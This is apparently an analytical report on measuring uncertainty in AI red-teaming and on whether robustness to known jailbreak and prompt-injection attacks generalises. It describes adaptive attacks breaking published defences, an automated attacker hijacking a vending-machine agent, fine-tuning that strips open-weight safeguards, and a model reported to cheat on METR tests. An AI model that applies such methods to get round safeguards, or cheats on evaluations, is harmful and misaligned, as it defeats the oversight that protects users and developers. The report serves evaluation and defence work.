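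In practice, testers don't know ρ. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that takes the correlation from the data. For each request, the tester adds up the differences between its results and the overall average, then squares the sum:

standard error = (1/n) × √( sum over requests of (sum of differences for that request)² ).

At the bank, the seven poems came from six of the twenty requests, and the clustered standard error is 2.6 percentage points, the same as the simple one. If all seven had come from two requests, one that worked on all five tries and one that worked twice, the success rate would still be 7%, but the clustered standard error would be 5.2 points.

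Different requests can also form a cluster if they are closely related. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. The 24 requests for bomb-making instructions in AdvBench probably form such a cluster.

A result of zero successes needs even more care. Suppose testers make 100 attempts at each of 300 requests and all 30,000 fail. If ρ, the correlation between attempts at the same request, were 0.5, these attempts would be worth about 594 independent ones. The 95% upper limit on the success rate would then be roughly 0.5%, about fifty times the 1 in 10,000 they would get by treating all the attempts as independent. The testers can't estimate ρ without any successes, but they can avoid the problem by counting requests instead of attempts. If they chose the 300 requests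 independently, they can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of such requests would succeed within 100 attempts.

### Comparing two versions

A developer often wants to know whether a new version resists attacks better than the old one. If both are tested on the same requests, Miller advises analysing the difference on each request instead of comparing two averages. Requests that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other, so taking differences removes some of the noise. The variance of the estimated difference falls by half, by his formula, if the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5.

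Small tests can miss a real difference between two models. Suppose the models' true scores on each question are spread evenly between 0 and 1, have a correlation of 0.5, and can be measured without noise. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 727 questions by Miller's formula. (Miller gives 969 because he puts the reduction in variance at a third instead of a half.) With 198 questions and a single right-or-wrong answer to each, a comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. Sampling ten answers per question would lower this to about 7 points.

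OpenAI reported that the share of safe responses to its most severe biology requests fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the error rates in Miller's example, reliably detecting a drop of this size would take about 3,300 requests per model if each model received a separate set, and fewer in a paired comparison, where both receive the same requests. OpenAI calls the change a slight regression but doesn't give the number of requests beside it, so a reader can't tell whether the drop is larger than chance would produce.

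### Bayesian and hierarchical methods

A confidence interval doesn't give the probability that the true rate lies inside it, though people often read it that way. Bayesian methods do give such a probability, but they need a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the tester believed about the success rate before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After s successes in n independent tries, the updated distribution is

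Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s).

With a uniform prior, observing no successes in 300 tries gives a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.99%, almost the same as the 95% upper confidence limit for zero successes.

The limit depends on the choice of prior. Jeffreys' prior, another common default, puts more weight on rates close to 0% and 100%, and lowers the limit from 0.99% to about 0.64%. Bowyer and colleagues argue that a broad prior lets the data determine the results, and in their simulations the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than intervals based on the normal approximation, even when the prior was wrong. This is reassuring for ordinary tests, but when no attack has succeeded, the data can't correct a prior that is too optimistic, so the report should state the prior and show the limit under at least one other.

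Bayesian methods are more useful when the data have several levels. Bowyer and colleagues propose a hierarchical model for clustered questions, with an overall success rate θ and a separate rate for each group of questions, drawn from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)). The larger d is, the more similar the groups are. The correlation within a group is 1/(1 + d), so the correlation of 0.5 in the earlier example corresponds to d = 1. In their simulations of clustered data, only this model produced intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. Intervals based on clustered standard errors had too little coverage when the samples were small. The comparison somewhat favours the hierarchical model, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from that model.

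According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), benchmark results often rest on unstated assumptions, mix up different measures of performance, or don't quantify uncertainty adequately (summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). NIST's February 2026 guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), uses generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate how difficult each question is and how much of the variation comes from each source.

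The guidance is about benchmarks, but the same kind of model could handle red teaming:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = overall level + request effect + team effect.

Here p is the chance that a given team's attempt at a given request succeeds. The model treats request and team effects as random draws and estimates how widely each varies. The interval would then reflect differences in skill between teams, if enough teams take part.

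Suppose three teams each make 1,000 independent attempts and succeed on 1%, 2% and 12% of them. Pooling all 3,000 attempts gives a success rate of 5% plus or minus 0.8 points. If the three teams are treated as a sample of all the teams that might have tested the system, a standard calculation gives 5% plus or minus 15 points. That range includes negative success rates, which are impossible, and three teams are too few for the calculation to be reliable, but it shows that the pooled interval is a poor guide to what a fourth team would find. For a release decision, the 12% probably matters more than the average, since attackers can copy the best team's method.

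Methods for carrying every source of error through to the final figure are unfinished. In the report on its ARIA pilot evaluation, NIST lists capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty among the methods it is still developing.

### What developers and testers publish

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, FAR.AI reports the number of combinations it tried, 95% Wilson intervals for its counts of universal jailbreaks, and the week in which it tested the models. It also lists what it left out and warns that finding no universal jailbreak "does not guarantee security". The intervals reflect only the uncertainty from sampling combinations, but the report tells readers about most of the other sources of uncertainty.

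OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports uncertainty less consistently, with intervals for some of its capability results. The AI Security Institute scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.0% ± 9.8% on expert-level cybersecurity tasks, compared with 85.0% ± 11.6% for GPT-5.5. The interval for Sol extends to 104.8%, which is impossible. In its checklist, *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* warns against symmetric error bars for this reason. If the score came from 19 successes on 20 independent tasks, the Wilson interval would be 76.4% to 99.1%.

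The card gives counts for other results, so readers can work out the uncertainty. The institute reported that Sol completed a simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. An exact test shows that if the two models were equally capable, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

OpenAI conveys the uncertainty in its main jailbreak test by cautioning that the results are only directional. The caution is honest, but readers can't tell from it how large the error might be.

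The table of filter results gives neither intervals nor the size of the test set. The two-stage system flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology material. If the test set had about 100 examples, the share it misses could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. With 1,000 examples, the range would be 4% to 7%.

The success rate is also uncertain when a test records no successful attacks. On a test of known prompt injections that arrive through connected apps, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000, so no attack succeeded, to three decimal places. With 300 independent attempts, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 1%, and with 3,000 it would be about 0.1%, but the table doesn't give the number of attempts. The same model scored 0.910 on a related test of search and function calling that used stronger attacks. An interval around the first score wouldn't have predicted the second, because the difference comes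 from the attacks and the setting rather than chance.

OpenAI is more careful when it reports that its best automated jailbreak had a 0% success rate after repairs, because it limits the claim to "this attack". It measures the automated search in GPU hours, and says that four outside organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month. It doesn't say how many hours they worked, how many attempts they made or how many jailbreaks they found. The AI Security Institute's jailbreaks took "hours", but the public card doesn't give the number of people or unsuccessful searches. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which advised on the release, had a fuller internal report, so it may have seen figures that the card omits.

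In two places, the card deals well with uncertainty that an ordinary confidence interval would miss. One concerns tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often. Because the score depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating, METR did not consider it a robust measurement.

OpenAI also checked one of its forecasting methods against real use. To predict how often a new model will break its content policies, OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations and has the new model write the last reply. When it did this with GPT-5.5, whose real rates it already knew, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2. These conversations are mostly not attacks, so the check provides little evidence about jailbreaks. This measured error is still a much better guide to the forecast's total error than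 an interval based on sample size.

Testers have fewer ways to deal with changes after the test. They can report the version and date tested, and repeat the test when the system changes. In March 2026, NIST followed its guidance on statistical models with a report on the challenges of monitoring AI systems in use.

### A model statement

The following statement for the bank's chatbot shows how a short report could cover all six sources of uncertainty. Its numbers are invented.

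> From 2 to 20 March, two outside teams of three people spent 240 hours in total attacking version 4.2 of the chatbot, using ordinary customer accounts with all filters on and account bans off. An attack succeeded if the chatbot gave an answer unrelated to banking. The teams tried their strongest fixed attack once on each of 300 requests, drawn at random from 5,000 off-topic requests in the bank's records. A language model judged the answers and found no successes, which gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 1.0% per attempt. In a separate check against human labels, the model recognised 45 of 50 real successes (90%, 95% Wilson interval 79% to 96%). If it recognises only 79%, the limit rises to 1.3%. An adaptive attack, with up to 50 attempts per request, succeeded on 4 of 100 other requests from the same records (4%, exact 95% interval 1.1% to 9.9%), and people confirmed all four successes.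 Only one team found this attack, so a third team might find a better one. The intervals cover the choice of requests and the randomness of the chatbot's answers, but not attacks that neither team tried. Nobody tested voice messages, languages other than English, or conversations of more than 20 turns. On 24 March the bank changed the output filter. The teams then repeated each of the four successful prompts 20 times, and every attempt failed, but nobody has searched for new attacks on the changed version.

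## Does robustness to the strongest known attack carry over to untested attackers?

One working jailbreak proves that a system has a weakness, but a search that finds none doesn't prove the system is secure, because testers can try only some of the possible attacks. The highest success rate they measure is a lower bound on what the best attack would achieve, however many times they repeat the same attack.

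Failed searches can still be evidence. Someone who finds no leak in a roof during a storm has learned something about the roof, and someone who looks on a dry day hasn't. What matters is how likely the search was to succeed if there was something to find. Let q be the probability, before the search, that attackers could find a serious weakness, and let d be the probability that the search would find such a weakness. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

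Pr(weakness, given a failed search) = q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

Suppose a release team starts 90% sure that outsiders could find a universal jailbreak. If a search with a 90% chance of detecting one finds nothing, the team's confidence should fall to 47%. If the search had only a 10% chance of detecting one, the team's confidence should fall only to 89%, however many prompts the testers sent.

Whether robustness to the strongest known attack carries over to untested attackers depends largely on attack coverage, the share of what real attackers could try that the test represents. The number of techniques tested is a poor measure of coverage, because fifty techniques may exploit the same weakness, and a technique that fails in its published form may work once someone adjusts it to the target. To estimate d, testers can run the same search on systems in which other people have already found weaknesses.

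### What happened with image classifiers

Research on image classifiers showed how much it matters to adapt an attack to the defence. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers published many defences with evidence that known attacks failed against them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined defences from one leading conference and broke most of them. Many of the defences had only disrupted the usual gradient search, and attacks designed to get around that disruption exposed the remaining weakness.

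Testing each defence with attacks adapted to it then became the expected practice, but defences tested this way still failed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke another group of published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. Designers may stop attacking their own defence sooner than an outsider would because they want it to succeed.

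Nasr and colleagues think that defences are tested less rigorously in language model research today than they were in image research a decade ago. Papers often use a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or run a generic attack such as GCG with little compute and without adapting it to the defence. Their study measures how much these tests can miss.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The study covers 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Three add instructions to the model's input, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text. Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters meant to detect attacks, and two rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

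Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker and, for each defence, chose the ones they expected to work best. All four kinds repeatedly propose inputs, score the results, keep the most promising attempts and revise them.

- **Gradient search** uses the model's weights. They ran it against only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacker model on its own results. For each target, the attacker ran 32 sessions of five attempts, and it could read the methods section of the paper that described the defence.
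- **Evolutionary search** has one language model rewrite earlier attempts and another rate the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- **People** competed in an online contest.

The evolutionary search attacked agents (models that can use tools such as email and calendars) in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the injection made the agent carry out the attacker's task, for two of the underlying models and seven of the defences. The fixed attack is a standard template from the benchmark.

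| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (instructions) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (instructions) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
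| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The other five defences did no better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. RPO, which adds an optimised instruction, failed against 96% of gradient attacks and 98% of reinforcement-learning attacks. StruQ, another training defence, failed in every case tested. Against Data Sentinel, which uses a hidden check, the attacker got the model to do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. Circuit Breakers, a training defence against jailbreaks, failed 100% of the time. According to Derya and Sunar, Schwinn and Geisler had already reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers by making three changes to an attack from its original evaluation.

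With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack scored 0% on all eight versions of the agent, including the one with no defence, so it could not show whether any defence worked. If it ran on the same 80 scenarios, the 95% upper limit on its success rate would be about 3.7% for each version. That limit is correct for the fixed attack, but the adaptive search succeeded on between 47% and 81% of scenarios.

When the search for these attacks succeeded, it typically took only 13 to 110 queries, and Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategies. A developer could have listed all of these strategies and still missed the attacks, because the list would not have included the adjustments to each target. Inside knowledge helped but wasn't always necessary. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.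 However, the attacks on the filters used the filters' confidence scores, which an ordinary customer might not see.

Some defences reduced the attack success rate. PIGuard brought it down from 100% to 71% on Gemini, but the share of benchmark tasks the agent completed also fell, from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, though they didn't test this.

### The human contest

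The contest had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed an injection into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and earned more points for shorter attacks. Nobody told them which defence was running, or whether there was one, but every challenge was beaten by at least one of them.

People and the evolutionary search both attacked 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the people, since there were hundreds of them and the search ran only once per combination. Of the three individuals who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A single expert was therefore about as good as the search, and the group did better because it was large and varied, as the attackers of a released model would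 be.

Often only a few per cent of submissions succeeded, and this share is hard to interpret. In the PromptGuard challenge, a larger share succeeded with the filter than without it on five of the six models. This is probably because different people put different amounts of effort into the two versions, not because the filter helped the attackers. For a contest, it is more informative to report whether anyone succeeded and after how many attempts.

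Nasr and colleagues attacked mostly research defences, one at a time. Hosted frontier models have several layers of defence and also ban users, so the rates above don't predict how often attacks on those models would succeed. But the study shows that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is almost worthless as evidence about adaptive ones.

### Do attacks transfer between agents?

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, published a similar finding in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Agent hijacking is prompt injection aimed at an agent. The institute extended the AgentDojo benchmark in a joint exercise with its British counterpart and tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The benchmark's existing attacks rarely worked, but the strongest of the red team's new attacks usually did. According to a summary of the study by the software company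 Weights & Biases, repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, a contest in which participants attacked 22 agents in 44 scenarios, each with rules the agent was supposed to follow. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, nearly 2,000 people took part between 8 March and 6 April 2025 and submitted 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

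That is a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt, but participants made many attempts and broke every agent. If every agent appeared in every scenario, they averaged about 1,860 attempts per combination of agent and scenario. Zou and colleagues then built a benchmark from attacks that had already worked on the agents they tested or similar ones, which partly explains why its success rate on the tested agents was close to 100%. We can infer little from that rate about how a later model would do.

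A more useful figure for predicting that is the share of attacks that transfer, meaning that they also work on a model they were not written for. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025), a talk about the contest, puts this share at 15% to 50%. At that rate, an attacker can practise on a model with no account bans, then try a dozen successful attacks on a new model with a good chance that at least one works. But if half or more of the attacks on one model fail on the next, testers who rely on old attacks will overestimate the next model's robustness, even if its designers have improved nothing.

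### An attacker built by the developer

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attempt to go beyond fixed lists of attacks by training an attacker model through self-play. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure in a defending model, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack while still completing their task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks. OpenAI then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6.

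OpenAI reran the scenarios of a public prompt-injection contest with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. In Nasr and colleagues' study, however, people collectively did better than the software. The results may differ because OpenAI used an enormous amount of computing to train GPT-Red, though it doesn't say how many attempts each side had.

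On OpenAI's test of known injections through connected apps, the share of attacks resisted rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 100% for GPT-5.5. Yet OpenAI reports that by the end of GPT-Red's training, it could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. The scenarios weren't the same, but the perfect score on known injections did not mean that GPT-5.5 was safe from prompt injection.

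The results for GPT-5.6 Sol vary widely with the attacker:

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Source of the attacks | Success rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected apps | Known attacks | 0.0% | Not stated |
| Search and function calling | Strengthened versions of known attacks | 9.0% | Not stated |
| Direct attacks by the user | GPT-Red | 0.05% | Attempt |
| Instructions hidden in other material | GPT-Red | 3.77% | Attempt |
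| Instructions hidden in other material | Participants in Gray Swan's public contests | 27.0% | Scenario, within 15 attempts |

The first two rows come from the system card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the 3.77% and slightly lower rates for the two smaller models. The last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes Sol's successor. The company Gray Swan runs red-teaming contests, including the one Zou and colleagues analysed. In the direct attacks, the user tries to override the operator's instructions, so these attacks are more like jailbreaks than like the hidden line in the bank's brochure.

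The 0.05% is the most impressive figure in the table, but it is probably the least informative about untested attackers. OpenAI trained Sol on attacks by GPT-Red, then tested it on GPT-Red's attacks in new scenarios. Similarly, Nasr and colleagues note that training made image classifiers meaningfully robust only when researchers optimised the attacks during training, and then only against those kinds of attack.

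The two models' results allow a rough check of how far the gains carry over. From Sol to Astra, GPT-Red's success rate with hidden instructions fell from 3.77% to 0.21% per attempt, a factor of about 18. On Gray Swan's set of 1,810 attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three. The difference in units doesn't explain the gap, because 15 independent attempts at 0.21% each would succeed at most 3.1% of the time, well below 8.5%. So the outsiders' attacks worked better on Astra than GPT-Red's, which OpenAI had trained it to resist.

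Some of Astra's robustness carried over to outside attacks, but much less than OpenAI's own test would suggest. Even the 8.5% may be too low an estimate for determined attackers, because nobody had adapted the attacks to Astra. Gray Swan selected them from contests held months before Astra's release.

### When different people attack the same system

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers did better against private testers than in a later public challenge. The classifiers are filters trained on examples that a language model wrote, following a list of rules about what to allow and what to block. Over about two months in 2024, outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype, and none found a jailbreak universal enough to meet the programme's standard. Anthropic then rebuilt the filters because the prototype refused too many harmless requests. In February 2025 it opened the public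 challenge, and within about a week one participant had found a universal jailbreak. Both the attackers and the filters had changed, so we can't tell from this result which change mattered more.

In 2026 Anthropic described a successor that evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it, because attackers had learned to break harmful material into pieces that looked harmless on their own. Testers had not found a universal jailbreak against it when Anthropic published the results, but they had not found one against the first version before the public challenge either.

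GPT-5.6 Sol provides a sharper contrast. FAR.AI's search, which tried 1,500 fixed combinations of public techniques, found no universal jailbreak, while experts at the AI Security Institute found them for cyber misuse in every round of testing. Several differences between the two tests could explain this:

- **Adaptation.** FAR.AI's attacks stayed the same whatever the model did. The institute's experts could change theirs after each failure.
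- **Access.** The experts had grey-box access to the safeguards, while FAR.AI had only what a customer has.
- **Version.** OpenAI kept changing the safeguards until launch, so the released system may have been harder to break.
- **Definition.** FAR.AI applied its 75% threshold. The institute's jailbreaks included some that worked through long tasks, such as finding software flaws and building exploits, which FAR.AI's requests may not resemble.

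Nobody has published a test that separates these, such as a repeat of the institute's jailbreaks from an ordinary account on the version that FAR.AI attacked. For now, the comparison shows only that adaptive experts with good access may still succeed when a large static search fails.

### Can varied tests justify a forecast?

A developer who accepts all this could still argue by induction that, although no single failed search for an attack proves much, many failed searches by different people under different conditions might. Engineers trust bridges and aircraft on roughly this basis.

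The argument works best if the testers are independent. The overlap between their findings can then indicate how many jailbreaks they missed. Suppose one team finds ten jailbreaks and another finds eight, and four are the same. The first team found half of the second team's jailbreaks, which suggests that it found about half of all jailbreaks, for a total of about 20. Together the teams know 14, so about six remain. If only one jailbreak was the same, the estimated total would be 80. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. The estimate is too low if both teams look in the same places, which is likely when they have read the same papers or worked with the same developer for years. OpenAI says that the four private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 know its systems well from earlier launches. This makes them better attackers but less independent. OpenAI doesn't report how much their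 findings overlapped.

If each new jailbreak took longer to find than the last, that would also be good evidence, because the easy ones might be running out. OpenAI says it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort, since it thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. But the system card contains no sign that the later rounds took the institute's experts longer than the earlier ones.

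A developer can address the problem with GPT-Red's 0.05% by testing against held-out attackers, which it keeps out of training. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak test came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and the attackers in its multi-turn test were also new to the model. Astra did better than earlier models in the multi-turn test, which OpenAI calls "promising evidence of robustness generalization". That seems fair, because Astra can't have improved by memorising those attackers' methods. However, OpenAI chose both the training and the test attackers, and they may have more in common with each other than with attackers from outside the company, so the Gray Swan test is stronger evidence.

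Fast repair makes the forecast less important, because a developer who can fix jailbreaks quickly doesn't need to prevent every one. If outsiders find a new universal jailbreak once a month on average and the developer removes it within three days, attackers have a working one about a tenth of the time. But the developer can fix only the jailbreaks it learns about, and an attacker who keeps one secret may use it for months. Repairs can also be incomplete. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of direct attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. For Sol, which had further training, OpenAI reports only that the rate is below 10%.

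Unlike the wind on a bridge, attackers choose where to attack, so they will concentrate on whatever the testers left out. Suppose there are 100 kinds of attack, and testers try 90 of them without success. If each of the other ten has an independent 5% chance of working, there is about a 40% chance that at least one does. That figure matters more than the much lower chance that a randomly chosen attack works, because real attackers keep trying and share what works.

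Attackers also improve after a model is released. A pre-release test uses the attacks and tools available at the time, but the model may stay on sale for a year. OpenAI has not released its automated attacker, GPT-Red, but the outline of its training method is public, and other people can build attackers on newer models. In one demonstration, GPT-Red developed attacks on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then used them on the real machine, cutting prices and cancelling another customer's order. An attacker with a good enough copy of the target system can do most of the work of developing an attack where the developer can't see it.

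How far the test results generalize therefore depends on the attacker in the threat model. If competent testers fail to find an attack, that is decent evidence that people who copy jailbreaks from forums and give up after an hour will fail too. Nasr and colleagues, who are otherwise harsh about filters, agree that filters can stop unsophisticated and opportunistic attackers. If the worry is a skilled group with months to spend, a developer should expect from the record so far that the group will find a successful attack. The tests can then help estimate how long that will take and what it will cost, but the developer shouldn't treat a measured success rate of zero as the group's chance of success.

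### Could a proof replace the search?

A proof of robustness would carry over to untested attackers, because it covers attacks that nobody has thought of. Cryptographers define exactly what it means to break a code, then prove that no attacker with limited computing power can do it unless some well-studied mathematical problem is easier than researchers believe. For some image classifiers, researchers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the label the classifier assigns to a given picture.

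Language is harder, because a small change in wording can change the meaning completely, and two requests for the same thing may have no words in common. One attempt at a guarantee is erase-and-check, which Derya and Sunar describe as checking every substring of a message. Suppose an attacker adds a string of odd characters to the end of a harmful request. One of the substrings is the original request, so if the filter recognises that request by itself, it will catch the attack whatever the attacker added.

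The proof is sound, but it covers only additions before or after the request. If the attacker rewords the request or turns it into a story, the message no longer contains the original and the guarantee doesn't apply. The proof also assumes that the filter recognises the plain request, so it gives no guarantee for requests the filter misses. Checking every substring takes a lot of computation, because a message of n tokens has n(n + 1)/2 of them, or about 500,000 for a message of 1,000 tokens. Each check also adds to the risk of blocking a harmless message.

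Guarantees are more promising against prompt injection. In some designs, such as CaMeL, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted material, so text in that material can't add an action to the plan. Nasr and colleagues left these "plan-then-execute" designs out of their experiments because the attacks were certain to fail in most of their scenarios.

If the bank's chatbot worked like this, a customer could ask it to summarise a brochure, and no hidden line could make it transfer money. The line could still affect the summary, perhaps by adding a recommendation for a particular savings account, because the guarantee covers the agent's actions but not its text. The design also rules out tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads, such as "do whatever my manager asks for in this email". Nasr and colleagues note that such designs suit only a limited set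 of tasks and make agents noticeably less useful.

None of this helps much with jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and the harm is in the answer. A proof would need an exact definition of a harmful answer, and even careful judges disagree about which answers qualify. Developers can realistically guarantee narrow properties, such as an agent never emailing an address its user hasn't approved, and they can enforce many of these with ordinary software outside the model. To find out whether a model will help someone build a weapon, they still have to rely on searching for attacks.

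## What changes when the model's weights are released?

So far the bank has run its chatbot on its own computers. If it published the weights, anyone could run a copy without the filters or retrain it to stop refusing, and the bank could neither monitor nor repair that copy. The 7% its testers measured applies to customers typing into the bank's own product, which an attacker would no longer have to use.

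According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), public disclosures don't suggest that leading open-weight developers rigorously test what their models can do after someone removes the safeguards. Developers have often reported how frequently their models refuse unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI study, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests the model as released, but determined attackers may retrain it.

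### What to measure instead

For an open-weight release, the tester needs to know how much dangerous capability remains after someone has altered the model as well as they can afford to. If S(M) is a model's score on a dangerous task, the quantity is

R(b) = the highest S(M′) among all altered versions M′ that cost at most b to make.

The budget b includes computing, data and expertise. R(b) can only rise as b grows. As with jailbreaks, testers can measure only a lower bound on R(b). The safeguard stops mattering once b exceeds what the same help would cost elsewhere.

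A success rate per attempt is even less informative for retraining attacks than for prompts. If a way of retraining the model works on one run in five, five independent runs have a 67% chance of at least one success. After one success, the attacker can use the retrained model for every later request or post it online for others.

Refusals are the easiest safeguard to remove. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They scored the answers to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, and kept only altered models that had lost at most 10% of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model had at least one altered version that averaged more than 0.74 out of 1. The 21 models included five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist attacks.

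The search needed a limit on lost capability because, without one, it found models that complied with everything but were too incompetent to be much use to an attacker. Picking the highest of up to 360 scores probably exaggerates the result slightly, but that seems unlikely to explain why any of the defences failed.

### How claims of durable safeguards failed

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two of these. RepNoise trains a model so that harmful material produces something close to random noise in its internal activations. Its designers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after an attacker had retrained it on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR makes a model unlearn knowledge relevant to weapons, then trains it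 against simulated attempts to restore that knowledge. Its designers claimed that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of retraining, each a small update to the weights.

Qi and colleagues used the designers' models and code. For RepNoise, they changed only two things. They shuffled the training examples, which the original code had kept in a fixed order, and ran each attack five times. Under two of the settings, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one.

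Qi and colleagues tested TAR on the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Before any attack, the TAR-protected model scored about 25%, the same as guessing. The TAR paper had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run exceeded 60% for all three, close to the original model's score. The TAR paper's figures were accurate, since they fell within the range of the reruns, but each came from a single run. Results varied widely between runs, and an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result.

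The attacks also became more reliable when the testers used standard training software instead of the designers' custom code, and when they modestly adjusted the training schedule. An earlier version of TAR scored above 45% without any retraining when the testers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A corrected version no longer had this weakness, but it often replied with gibberish to questions like "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model.

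*Representation Noising* (2024), the paper that introduced the RepNoise defence, acknowledges that the method's success depends heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. At the same setting, the defence survived three passes through the attacker's data with one seed but failed after one pass with another. The main results used a single conventional seed.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows how this can reverse a comparison. The same retraining attack, run with three seeds, gave these harmfulness scores, where lower is better:

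| Defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 |
| BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 |

RepNoise looks safer than BECON on the first seed alone. Against an attacker who can run the attack three times, the relevant figures are 44.35 and 27.47, and BECON is clearly safer.

Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still make attacks harder, but suggest that designers state their claims as narrowly as safe makers do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a specified set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim for a model would specify the kinds of alteration, the amount of computing and data, and the number of runs. Even then, resistance to retraining may be the wrong thing to rate. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run their own copy of a model can often manipulate its prompts or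 internal representations instead, with much less effort.

### Does altering a model predict how it handles unseen prompts?

Altering a model might also help evaluators account for attacks they haven't tested. If retraining brings out more harmful behavior than any prompt does, its result could serve as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt attack would achieve, even for a hosted model.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B. Eight unlearning methods had suppressed the model's knowledge of dual-use biology to varying degrees. The team tried five attacks through prompts and six that altered the weights or activations. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions and a score for the quality of ordinary conversation, for the original model and four of the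 unlearning methods.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best alteration | Conversation (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
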